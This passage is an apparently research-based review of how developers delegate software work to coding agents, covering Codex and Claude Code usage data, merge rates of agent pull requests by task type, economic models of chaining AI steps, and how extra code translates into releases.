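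Requests have grown much larger. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of individual users sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more. By May 2026, the figure was 25.6 per cent. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4 to 70.2 per cent.

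These figures count requests, including day-long tasks that the agent may have failed. They also rise when people use Codex more, because each extra request is another chance to cross the threshold. But heavier use alone would explain the rise in day-long tasks only if each user sent about fourteen times as many requests, so people probably started requesting longer tasks too.

The groups differed far more in how much they used Codex than in what they used it for. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1 per cent of individual users of OpenAI's products used Codex, compared with 17.3 per cent of users in organisations and almost all of OpenAI's staff. Many individual users have no software to write, so a comparison of engineers is fairer. Measured in tokens, the average engineer in an outside organisation got 26.8 per cent of their AI output from Codex and the rest from ChatGPT. For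 the average engineer at OpenAI, Codex's share had passed 90 per cent by March.

Both engineers have the same exposure score and can use the same product. Johnston and colleagues attribute such gaps to the setting: whether the agent can reach the relevant files and systems, what managers expect, what workers know, and whether the organisation has a way to review the output. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January. In the spring, Codex's share of their output rose from about 20 to 75 per cent within a month, while the company was running training sessions. OpenAI is an unusual employer because it doesn't limit its staff's use of AI and has a commercial interest in the result. Its figures therefore show how fast adoption can be with few obstacles, but they aren't a basis for predicting when other firms will follow.

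The product people choose also affects how much they delegate. In a separate report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 to 5, for 31 types of output. Ratings for 26 of them were higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products. The median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in those other products but a single prompt in Claude Code. About two thirds of the overall difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and a gap remained when the same model did the work. Whether a task is automated or augmented therefore doesn't depend only on the task.

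### Agent pull requests by type of work

Pull requests show whether developers kept an agent's work, a decision made after session records end. Most studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a public dataset of those that coding agents opened on GitHub. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, counted 33,596 of these pull requests by type, all from before August 2025 and from projects with at least 100 stars. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, calculated merge rates for 7,156 pull requests from the same dataset, including only closed ones with a comment from someone other than the creator.

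| Type of change | Share of agent pull requests (Rahman and colleagues) | Merge rate (Pinna and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Chores, such as version updates | 2.7% | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 11.6% | 82.1% |
| Style | 0.6% | 78.1% |
| Continuous integration (automatic building and testing) | 1.2% | 75.0% |
| Build settings | 1.9% | 72.5% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 6.8% | 71.2% |
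| Features | 43.0% | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 24.1% | 66.0% |
| Tests | 7.0% | 61.5% |
| Performance | 1.0% | 55.4% |

The routine rule predicts merge rates well but the number of pull requests badly. If features, bug fixes and performance work count as non-routine and everything else counts as routine, apart from refactoring, which can be either, there are 18 pairs of one routine and one non-routine type. The routine type has the higher merge rate in 16 of these pairs but more pull requests in only 5. Features and bug fixes, which the rule predicts will stay with people, make up two thirds of the pull requests agents submitted.

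This result doesn't depend much on which tasks count as routine. If only chores, style, build settings and continuous integration count, and refactoring is classed as non-routine, the rule orders 21 of 24 pairs correctly for merge rates and 3 of 24 for volume. One agent doing a lot of easy work doesn't explain the result either. In the unfiltered figures from Rahman and colleagues, the original version of the rule orders between 15 and 18 of the 18 pairs correctly for each of the four agents with the most pull requests.

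Both of the rule's mistakes on merge rates involve tests. Tests often follow a pattern, but maintainers merged them less often than features. This fits the suspicion that tests are easy to write but hard to judge.

Another count seems to contradict the volume figures. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) examined 9,428 agent pull requests in Python projects up to November 2025 and found that documentation was the most common topic, followed by dependency management and testing. They conclude that developers mainly use agents for repetitive, well-structured tasks. However, an algorithm sorted the pull requests into 24 topics by their wording. New features could fall under user interfaces, cloud services, connections to language models, function implementation and several other topics, while documentation was a single topic.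 The ranking depends heavily on how finely each kind of work is divided, so it is weak evidence that routine work dominates.

Their merge rates agree better with the other studies. Configuration, dependency updates and documentation had high merge rates, while function implementation and work on language-model features had low ones. Changes to licences and access-token handling had some of the highest rates, although developers rarely gave agents either kind of work. Agents can thus have a high merge rate on work that developers mostly do themselves.

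### What a merge measures

Routine changes may have high merge rates for reasons unrelated to the agents' ability. Pinna and colleagues mention that reviewers may hold documentation to a lower standard than code. An error in documentation rarely stops a program, so reviewers have less reason to look closely. Routine changes may also be smaller, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which maintainers merged larger agent changes less often.

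Many pull requests receive little visible scrutiny. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 90.6 per cent of the pull requests they studied. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which 61.4 per cent of agent pull requests had no record of a human review. It also cites a study in which only 35.7 per cent of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. Maintainers also close pull requests because they duplicate other work, or abandon them without a decision.

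Merge rates also depend on who opens the pull request. Rahman and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the features Codex wrote were merged, but only 61 per cent of the documentation GitHub Copilot wrote. Averaged over types of work, Codex's merge rate was 38 points higher than Copilot's. The gap shrinks to about 10 points in Pinna and colleagues' sample, which leaves out open pull requests and those that nobody else commented on. Developers who use Codex often open its pull requests from their own accounts and then merge them, so its high rate partly reflects people accepting work they requested themselves.

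Performance work is the clearest example of how little a merge can show. Passing tests show that a change hasn't broken the program, but only a measurement can show that it has made the program faster. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in *Merged, Not Measured*. Of the 1,105 that were no longer open, 57 per cent had been merged. No reason was given for 61 per cent of the rejections, and only 3 per cent of the discussions included a request for a measurement.

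In one case, the owner of an audio project merged a 19-line fix four minutes after opening it. The new code was supposed to save frequency data so that zooming wouldn't require a fresh calculation. But it checked a field that it never filled in, so the program kept repeating the calculation.

Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 merged fixes and timed the code before and after each one. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three sped up the program by less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that its tests didn't cover. The sample included only fixes that the researchers could build and run in isolation, so the proportions may not hold for all merged fixes. Using a less thorough method, they also reran 23 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement. They could fully reproduce the claimed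 gain in only six, so maintainers were often right, knowingly or not, to reject these fixes.

A project's record of merging agent pull requests predicted whether a performance fix would be merged. Maintainers who had previously merged few agent pull requests accepted 33 per cent of the fixes, while those who had merged nearly all accepted 84 per cent. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, they detected no effect from the cause of the slowness, the presence of tests or an attached measurement. Fixes that replaced existing code were more likely to be merged than those that mainly added to it.

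People's performance pull requests often lack reported measurements too, but maintainers accept them more readily. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 that showed no sign of AI involvement, submitted up to June 2026. Maintainers merged 54.4 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 73.3 per cent of the others. About 42 per cent of each group included a performance figure. Agents used much the same optimisation techniques as people, though they relied less on benchmarks for most of the period. The general difficulty of getting performance changes accepted therefore doesn't fully explain the agents' low merge rate.

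A merge is also weak evidence of how a change will turn out later. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number by people and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs at a similar or lower rate, with mostly insignificant differences. That is reassuring, but it covers only work that developers chose to hand over and then accepted, so a forecaster can't use it to predict how agents would do on the work developers kept.

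This selection can also hide progress. Suppose maintainers would merge 90 per cent of an agent's easy features and 30 per cent of its hard ones. If developers hand over only easy features, the merge rate is 90 per cent. If they come to trust the agent and half the features they hand over are hard, the rate drops to 60 per cent, although the agent is no worse and is doing more of the work.

### The missing denominator

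A forecaster wants to know how much of each kind of work agents have absorbed. Neither the number of sessions nor the number of pull requests gives this, because some kinds of work are simply more common. A better measure of where developers favour agents is

$$I_i = \frac{u_i}{\tau_i}$$

where $u_i$ is the share of agent use that goes to task $i$ and $\tau_i$ is the share of developers' working time that the task takes. Fixing accounted for 26 per cent of Claude Code sessions. If developers spend 20 per cent of their time on fixing, $I$ is 1.3 and they turn to agents more for fixing than for other work. If they spend 40 per cent, $I$ is 0.65 and they turn to agents less.

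A survey of how developers spend their time would supply $\tau_i$, but neither the Claude Code study nor the Codex study combines its usage shares with such a survey. The survey would need to use the same categories as the usage data and separate coding from meetings and review. It would also need to predate the agents, because a task that agents had largely taken over would otherwise appear to need little time. Even then, $I$ would measure only relative use. If agents did 2 per cent of all development work, their use could be heavily skewed towards testing while people still did nearly all of the testing.

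The closest substitute is a comparison of what the same developers submit with and without an agent. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) matched pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 to others by the same developers in the same projects, and classified 213 merged agent pull requests and 221 merged human ones by hand. Bug fixes made up 31 per cent of each group and features about 27 per cent. Tests appeared in 18.8 per cent of the agent pull requests and 4.5 per cent of the human ones. Refactoring (24.9 against 14.9 per cent) and documentation (22.1 against 14.0) were also more common in the agent group, while chores were much less common (3.8 against 10.4).

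With this denominator, the routine rule does better than it did on raw volume, but only slightly better than guessing. The routine type has the higher ratio of agent to human share in 10 of the 18 pairs, and guessing would get 9. Agents write many features mostly because there are many features to write. Chores are among the work developers were least inclined to give to Claude Code, even though they have the highest merge rate. The delegation rule suggests that this is because a developer can do a chore such as changing a version number in a minute, so explaining the job to an agent and checking the result would save no time.

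The figures for tests overstate the gap between agent and human work. Forty per cent of the agent pull requests served more than one purpose, compared with 12 per cent of the human ones, and the second purpose was often a test for the new code. Watanabe and colleagues counted every purpose, which raises the agent's share in almost every category. As a share of all purposes counted, tests are about three times as common in agent work, not four. The human sample also contained only ten pull requests with tests, and the agent pull requests all came from an early version of one agent.

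### What professionals call suitable

Developers' opinions offer another forecast. The developers Huang and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2025 also described in their own words which tasks they would and wouldn't give to an agent. Developers mentioned documentation 20 times as suitable and never as unsuitable. Tests had 19 mentions in favour and 2 against, and general refactoring had 18 in favour and 3 against. Except for simple bugs, opinion on debugging was more divided, with 12 mentions in favour and 8 against.

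The respondents were much more doubtful about other work. They mentioned high-level planning 13 times as suitable and 23 times as unsuitable. The corresponding counts were 2 and 15 for business logic and domain knowledge, 3 and 17 for work with existing or legacy code, 3 and 9 for performance-critical code, and 3 and 8 for continuous integration and deployment. The small counts are weak evidence because respondents mentioned whatever tasks came to mind rather than voting on a fixed list.

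The respondents were right that documentation would be easy to get accepted and performance work hard, but they were too optimistic about tests, at least as maintainers judged them. Their most striking error was calling deployment unsuitable when operating software already made up about 14 per cent of Claude Code sessions, a share that reached 21 per cent within six months. In the 2025 data, 75 per cent of agents' changes to continuous integration were also merged. The developers may have had riskier work in mind, such as releasing to a live system, or their opinions, formed on one generation of models, may have been out of date by the next.

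### Grading the forecasts

The forecasts do better or worse depending on whether the question is what developers hand over or what maintainers accept.

| Forecast | What developers hand over | What maintainers merge |
|---|---|---|
| Routine rule | Poor. Features and bug fixes are two thirds of agent pull requests, and adjusting for human work leaves the rule near chance. | Good. It orders 16 of 18 pairs correctly. |
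| 2023 rubric | Right that agents would be used for features and bug fixes, but too coarse to rank them. | No forecast, because most types share the top score. |
| Features of the task: length, checkability, clear goal | Mixed. It expects little use for chores that people can do in a minute only if the cost of delegating is added. | Fairly good. It puts updates first and tests below features, but debugging and features tie. |
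| Developers' opinions | Mixed. They missed the growth in operating software. | Right about documentation and performance, wrong about tests and continuous integration. |

All four forecasts were that people would keep most of the planning, and in Claude Code sessions they did. Because the forecasts agree on this point, it can't be used to tell which of them is best.

The ranking by task features has an unfair advantage because some of its evidence is newer than the pull requests. The rubric deserves more credit than its coarse scores suggest, because in 2023 its raters gave high scores to programming work that the routine rule reserved for people, and developers have since handed much of that work to agents. A forecaster who relied on the routine rule would have expected agents to be limited to maintenance and missed most of the work they do.

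The rule may not keep predicting merge rates either. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's history with agents into four equal periods. In the early periods, routine topics such as continuous integration had much higher merge rates than function implementation, but by the last period many topics had rates between about 60 and 75 per cent. The rate for function implementation had risen, while the rates for tests and dependency updates had fallen. Developers may have learned to give agents clearer instructions, or may have started to hand over harder maintenance work, but merge rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

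## How neighbouring steps change what is automated

All four forecasts give each kind of work its own score, but developers often hand over work in larger pieces. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug usually lets it find the cause, change the code and run the tests before looking at the results. Whether the agent should do one of these steps then depends partly on the neighbouring steps, so scoring tasks separately can rank them in the wrong order.

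Demirer and colleagues extend their single-step delegation rule to whole workflows. In their model, production is a fixed sequence of steps, all of which must be complete before it yields any output. Each step is manual, augmented or automated. A chain is a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last output, so the last step is augmented and the others are automated.

A chain from step $\ell$ to step $r$ takes, on average,

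$$\frac{t_{A,r}}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \cdots \times q_r}$$

minutes of human time. Here $t_{A,r}$ is the time it takes to prompt the agent and check the last step once, and each $q$ is the chance that the agent gets that step right. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, and the developer restarts the chain until one attempt succeeds. Adding a step therefore leaves the checking time per attempt unchanged but increases the number of attempts. The firm chooses the arrangement of manual steps and chains that takes the least human time in total.

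### A step that people do better

The table uses the numbers from a three-step example by Demirer and colleagues, with times in minutes. Their example isn't about any particular kind of work, so the bug fix is only an illustration.

| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking | Success rate | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the cause of a bug | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 (AI: 26.3) |
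| Patch it | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 (AI: 11.7) |
| Write and run a test | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 (by hand: 8) |

If each step goes to whoever would do it faster alone, the bug fix takes 35.4 minutes. If the agent does all three steps and the developer checks only the test, it takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. In the second case the agent does the patching, even though it fails at that step 70 per cent of the time and the developer could do it in about half as long.

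Most of the saving comes from the first step, locating the cause. The agent does this reliably, but checking its answer takes a developer as long as finding the cause, because they have to read the same code. A chain avoids that check, but the agent also has to write the patch to get from the first step to the test without stopping.

How reliable the agent must be at patching depends on the neighbouring steps. On its own, the patch is worth delegating only if the agent succeeds at least 58 per cent of the time. If the agent can continue straight to the test, 43 per cent is enough. If the chain also includes the expensive first step, the break-even rate falls to about 12 per cent. A forecaster who scored patching alone would get the same answer in all three cases.

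### The same steps in a different order

In a second example, a workflow has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 to prompt and check, and the agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A hard step has the same numbers as the patch. Neither kind of step is worth delegating on its own, since even an easy one takes 8.6 minutes on average with AI.

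If easy and hard steps alternate, chaining doesn't help. An easy step followed by a hard one takes 16.7 minutes as a chain and 14 by hand, so people do every step themselves, which takes 28 minutes in total. If the two easy steps are next to each other, a chain does both in 12.2 minutes instead of the 16 they take by hand, and the total falls to 24.2. An exposure index would be the same for both orders, even though AI does half the steps when the easy ones are adjacent and none when they alternate with hard ones.

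In software, the steps might be those of handling a customer's complaint about odd behaviour. Suppose an agent is fairly good at reproducing the behaviour and writing a patch, but poor at deciding what the software ought to do and judging whether other customers rely on the old behaviour. If the developer decides what the software ought to do only after seeing the bug reproduced, that decision separates the two steps the agent is good at. If the issue already states what the software ought to do, the agent can reproduce the bug and patch it in one go, and the total is again 24.2 minutes. A team can therefore sometimes automate more by changing when it makes a decision, without a better model.

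Demirer and colleagues summarise this effect in a fragmentation index, which is higher when the steps that suit AI are scattered. If every check takes the same time, counted as one unit, and no step takes less than that by hand, the index is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} (1-q_i)\min\left\{t_{M,i},\, \frac{1}{q_i}\right\} + (q_1 + \cdots + q_m) - (q_1 q_2 + q_2 q_3 + \cdots + q_{m-1} q_m)$$

for a workflow of $m$ steps, where $t_{M,i}$ is the time step $i$ takes by hand. To see where it comes from, imagine a developer who knows in advance which steps the agent will get right at the first attempt. This developer would check each unbroken run of successes once and do every other step in whichever way is cheaper. The index is the expected cost of working like this.

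Only the last bracket depends on the order of the steps. If easy steps succeed 70 per cent of the time and hard steps 30 per cent, the bracket is 0.63 when easy and hard steps alternate and 0.79 when both easy steps come first, so clustering lowers the index by 0.16 of a check. The index approximates the lowest achievable cost, but the true minimum can be anywhere from 0.8 to 4 times the index, a range too wide to guarantee the correct ranking of two similar workflows.

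### Why better models can change little for a while

In the model, steady progress in AI can also have uneven effects. Each step's success rate is $q_i = \alpha^{d_i}$, where $\alpha$ is the general quality of the AI and $d_i$ is the difficulty of the step. Demirer and colleagues apply this to a workflow with only the last two steps of the first example, giving the patch a difficulty of 11 and the test a difficulty of 1. When $\alpha$ is 0.9, the success rates are roughly those in the table.

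| AI quality $\alpha$ | Cheapest arrangement | Human minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Both steps by hand | 14.0 |
| 0.6 | Patch by hand, test by AI | 12.7 |
| 0.8 | Patch by hand, test by AI | 11.0 |
| 0.9 | Patch by hand, test by AI | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | Both in one chain | 7.4 |
| 1.0 | Both in one chain | 4.0 |

The best arrangement changes at a quality of 0.5 and again at about 0.92. Between those thresholds, each improvement saves less than the one before. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 saves about half a minute, but going from 0.9 to 0.95 saves three minutes because the agent takes over the patch as well. A team that tried the chain at 0.9 would sensibly reject it because it took 14.2 minutes. If the team didn't try again, it would miss the gain from a slightly better model.

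A forecast extrapolated from recent savings could therefore be far too low. The model doesn't predict when the jump will come, though, because $\alpha$ and $d$ are abstract quantities that no standard benchmark measures. Different workflows would also cross their thresholds at different times, so total AI use could grow smoothly even if each team's use jumped.

### Evidence from occupations and business processes

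Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on 872 occupations, treating each O\*NET task as a step. They counted a task as exposed if human raters scored it 0.5 or 1 under the 2023 rubric, and as done by AI if it appeared with usable data in Anthropic's records of Claude conversations. By these measures, 44 per cent of tasks were exposed and 13 per cent were done by AI.

O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in a plausible sequence. They tested the model on shuffled steps from business processes that the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC) has documented with practitioners. It put 70 per cent of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and recovered the full sequence in 24 per cent of cases. On records of 215,715 real cases, such as traffic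 fines and loan applications, it got 68 per cent of neighbouring pairs right. The model therefore orders steps better than chance, but it reverses nearly a third of neighbouring pairs, and all three tests depend on which steps are neighbours.

The researchers used 525 groups of APQC processes as a second sample, with the advantage that no language model chose the order. APQC has no data on AI use, so they gave steps the labels of the O\*NET task with the most similar wording. Only 15 per cent of steps had a close enough match, and the researchers counted the rest as unexposed and done by hand.

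| Prediction | O\*NET occupations | APQC processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps occur in runs | Yes. Runs average 1.45 steps, longer than in practically all of 1,000 random reorderings. | Yes. Runs average 1.16 steps, against 1.09 in random reorderings. |
| AI is more likely to do a step if it does a neighbouring one | Yes, by 11 percentage points, or 5 to 6 within families of similar occupations. | Not tested, because there are too few comparable steps. |
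| AI does less when exposed steps are scattered | No detectable effect. | Yes, but the size of the effect varies widely with how close a match has to be. |

The first result strongly supports the claim that AI use clusters, but only weakly supports chaining. Anthropic's records match conversations to tasks one at a time, so two neighbouring AI tasks may come from separate conversations, with a person checking each result. More than half of the runs in the O\*NET data contain only one task. People also worked through most of the AI tasks with Claude instead of handing them over to it.

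The second result is harder to explain away. Differences in AI use between occupations can't be the only reason for it, because the effect is far larger in the real data than when tasks are shuffled within each occupation. The researchers also compared similar activities across occupations. In a February version of the paper, the effect was still 4 to 5 points when they compared only tasks classified as the same activity. However, neighbouring tasks may suit AI for a shared reason, such as involving the same documents, and the language model may have placed tasks together because they sound alike.

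The third prediction matters most for forecasting because it implies that two jobs with equal exposure will differ in AI use. The evidence for it has weakened. In February, Demirer and colleagues reported that occupations with more scattered exposed tasks used AI significantly less, but by October the effect had disappeared from the O\*NET sample. One likely reason is that the February analysis controlled only for tasks that scored 1, while its main measure of scatter also counted tasks that scored 0.5. Occupations with many 0.5 tasks would then look less scattered simply because more of their work was exposed. The later analysis uses the same set of tasks for the control and the measure of scatter.

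In the APQC sample, the estimated effect is negative under all eleven matching standards the researchers tried, but it ranges from -0.11 to -0.63 standard deviations of AI use per standard deviation of scatter. The results therefore support the predicted direction of the effect more strongly than any particular size.

None of these tests measures a software workflow directly, and O\*NET's entries for programmers are too coarse to show the handovers the model describes. The Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied are more relevant. Claude took around ten actions per prompt, so agents do carry out several operations without a person in between. The sessions don't show whether developers also delegate steps they could do better themselves, which is the model's more surprising prediction.

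### Errors that carry over

The formula multiplies the success rates together, which assumes that a failure at one step doesn't affect the chance of failure at another. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong.

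Hard tasks could explain part of this, because an agent will make many mistakes in a row on a task that is too hard for it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this objection to most of the evidence, but also cites an experiment in which inserting wrong outputs into a model's history made its later answers less accurate. Errors therefore do seem to cause further errors, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that 20 to 48 per cent of failures on three agent benchmarks resemble this pattern.

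The formula still holds if each success rate is the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier steps were right. The product of these rates is exactly the chance of a run with no mistakes, whatever happens after a first mistake. If each rate is instead the chance of getting a step right across all runs, the product is too low, because errors cluster in the same runs and leave more of the others free of mistakes.

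A small error in the estimated joint success rate can change whether any steps are automated. In the four-step example with alternating steps, the formula puts the joint success rate of an easy step and the hard step after it at 21 per cent. If the true rate were above 25 per cent, chaining the two steps would save time and the workflow would no longer be entirely manual.

Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the formula leaves out. In the runs that Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied, agents solved the task 30.5 per cent of the time after a first mistake. Software agents rarely noticed their own errors but often recovered because feedback from the environment, such as a failing test, exposed them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined computer-use workflows of more than 60 steps, where errors of judgement often produced no warning. These errors went unnoticed for a median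 of 17 steps, and 60 per cent surfaced only at the last step.

Good automatic tests should therefore allow longer chains. If tests let an agent repair half its failures on the easy steps, its success rate on each one rises from 70 to 85 per cent, and the two-step chain takes 8.3 minutes instead of 12.2.

### Retries and missed failures

Chaining all three steps of the bug fix takes nearly four attempts on average. If later attempts are likely to repeat the first one's mistake, the developer may do better to try the chain once and, if it fails, do the steps separately. This takes about 30 minutes on average, still less than 35.4, but the saving shrinks from 20 minutes to 5.

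Frequent failure also makes the final check more important. About 74 per cent of attempts at this chain fail somewhere, and in the model the developer always notices. If the check instead caught 95 per cent of failures, about one accepted fix in eight would be wrong, compared with fewer than one in a hundred if the agent did only the test. Under the earlier assumptions about the time lost to each defect, this adds about 4 minutes per fix in a prototype, where the chain is still worthwhile, and about 5 hours in a payment system. A chain that relies on an unreliable step is best suited to work where mistakes do little harm or the final check is very good.

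### When a long change is harder to review

The three-step example also assumes that four minutes of checking at the end is enough to show whether the agent found the right cause and patched it properly. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a longer chain may take longer to check. They argue that extending a chain would still save time if the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step on its own. The extra checking must be even quicker if the developer has to repeat it on every attempt.

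Suppose each additional step in the chain adds one minute to the check. Chaining all three steps with a single check at the end then takes 23.4 minutes. If the developer checks once after the patch and again after the test, the agent still does all three steps, but the total falls to 20.2 minutes. If each additional step adds more than about 5.3 minutes to the check, it is faster for the developer to go back to locating and patching the bug by hand.

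The effect is larger for long workflows. If each step in a long series of similar steps has a 95 per cent success rate, and a check takes 6 minutes regardless of length, the most efficient chain has 19 or 20 steps and takes 0.8 minutes of human time per step. If every step adds a minute to the check, the most efficient chain has only 8 steps and takes 2.6 minutes of human time per step. If a person could do each step in two minutes, the agent would be worth using in the first case but not in the second.

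Studies of pull requests suggest that larger ones are harder to review, though the studies don't measure reviewers' time directly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) summarises earlier research in which larger pull requests met more friction. For agents' pull requests, *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that size is more closely related to the number of comments and reviews than to the time to merge. Watanabe and colleagues found that size was one reason why maintainers rejected pull requests made with Claude Code. They also found that 54.9 per cent of the merged pull requests had a single commit, so many changes needed no visible revision.

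A long chain doesn't always produce a large change. An agent may reproduce a fault, read thousands of lines of code and rule out five possible causes before changing one line. If a good test exists, the developer can check that line quickly, and the model's assumption is reasonable. An agent that spends the same time building a feature across twenty files leaves far more to review. Chaining should therefore favour debugging over large features, even when both would take a person equally long. A team can split a large feature into several small pull requests, but reviewing each one separately uses up some of the time chaining was meant to save.

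## Why more code has not meant as much more software

A team that uses chains of AI steps to fix bugs faster doesn't necessarily ship much more software. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare the release, and getting the code sooner doesn't speed up this work. Any of these steps is a bottleneck if its limited capacity or quality holds back total output, however fast the other steps become. Economists have modelled bottlenecks in terms of the quality of each task and in terms of how much output code and human effort can produce together.

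### Tasks whose qualities multiply

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, making a product requires several tasks, and the product's value equals the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. One task done very badly can therefore make good work on the others almost worthless, as when a security hole ruins an otherwise excellent payment system.

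*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can give more attention to the rest and do them better. Gans calls this the focus mechanism in *The Last Ten Per Cent* and gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy.

Suppose a developer divides a 40-hour week equally between design, coding, testing and review. The quality of each task is proportional to the hours it gets, and ten hours give a quality of 1. An agent can do any of these tasks at a fixed quality, and the developer spreads the freed time evenly over the remaining tasks.

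| Tasks the agent does | Developer's hours on each remaining task | Value if the agent's quality is 1 | Value if the agent's quality is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 13.3 | 2.37 | 1.19 |
| Two | 20 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Three | 40 | 4.00 | 0.50 |

If the agent can take over only coding, and does it as well as the developer did, an average of task scores puts the job's exposure at 25 per cent. If customers wouldn't pay for better software, the firm would need 25 per cent less of the developer's time, because the developer could match the old quality in 30 hours. If they would pay, the firm has a reason to keep the developer for the full 40 hours, and the product is worth 2.37 times as much. So 25 per cent is the most time the firm could save without making the product worse. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that average task scores will overstate displacement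 when tasks are complements. They also find that workers' income can rise, because automation increases the value of the tasks they keep.

Scoring tasks separately can also mislead forecasts of adoption. If an agent is half as good as the developer at all four tasks, the developer should hand over one of them but not two. Each handover halves the quality of one task, and the time it frees makes up for that loss on the first task but not on the second. Gans and Goldfarb show that in other cases a firm may have to automate several tasks together before it benefits from automating any of them.

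The gains in the table assume that extra time keeps improving the work at the same rate, but a developer with 20 hours to review a small change will soon run out of things to check. If quality rises only with the square root of the hours, giving coding to an equally good agent raises the product's value by 54 per cent instead of 137 per cent, and the half-as-good agent isn't worth using. Gans points out that wages also become harder to predict once a firm could credibly automate the whole job.

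### Combining code with human effort

The O-ring example is about making one product better. To study how much more software developers produce, Demirer and colleagues use a different formula in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They treat the path from lines of code to releases as a series of layers, each of which combines the previous layer's output with more human effort. If the previous layer produces $A$ times as much and the effort at this layer stays the same, this layer's output grows by the factor

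$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight on the previous layer's output, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and human effort. When $\sigma$ is well below 1, extra code can't make up for a shortage of people to review it.

If a single layer combines code and review with equal weights ($\theta = 0.5$) and $\sigma$ is 0.25, so that $\rho$ is −3, doubling the code alone multiplies output by $(0.5/8 + 0.5)^{-1/3}$, or about 1.21. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and output still rises by only 26 per cent. Real software passes through several layers, which may have different weights.

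| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Rise in output if code doubles | Rise in output with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | No limit |

The elasticity makes a modest difference when code doubles and a very large one when code becomes almost free. A forecaster who has seen only small increases in code will therefore struggle to tell which row applies.

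### From commits to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and early 2026. They used Microsoft's internal records and traces in public projects to identify when each developer started using a tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had a similar number of commits over the previous 12 weeks, and opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters in the same year could have been using AI privately. They then compared how much each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption had changed from its earlier average.

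The table sets the measured gains beside the formula's predictions, which start from the measured rise in lines of code.

| Output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | Agents beside the developer, measured | Prediction if those agents only wrote code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | – | 741% | – |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
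| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

Adding the effects of all three generations of tools gives the study's headline result, 180 per cent more commits but only 30 per cent more releases. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release. Without those agents, the gain in commits is about 140 per cent, still nearly five times the gain in releases.

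The researchers fitted the formula to autocomplete alone because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The best fit was an elasticity of about 0.25 and a weight of about 0.75 on the previous layer's output. At those values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent, because the gain shrinks at each of the five later layers. Agents working beside the developer did about twice as well, presumably because they also help with files, commits and pull requests. A tool's effect on finished software therefore depends on both how much code it writes and how far along the process it helps.

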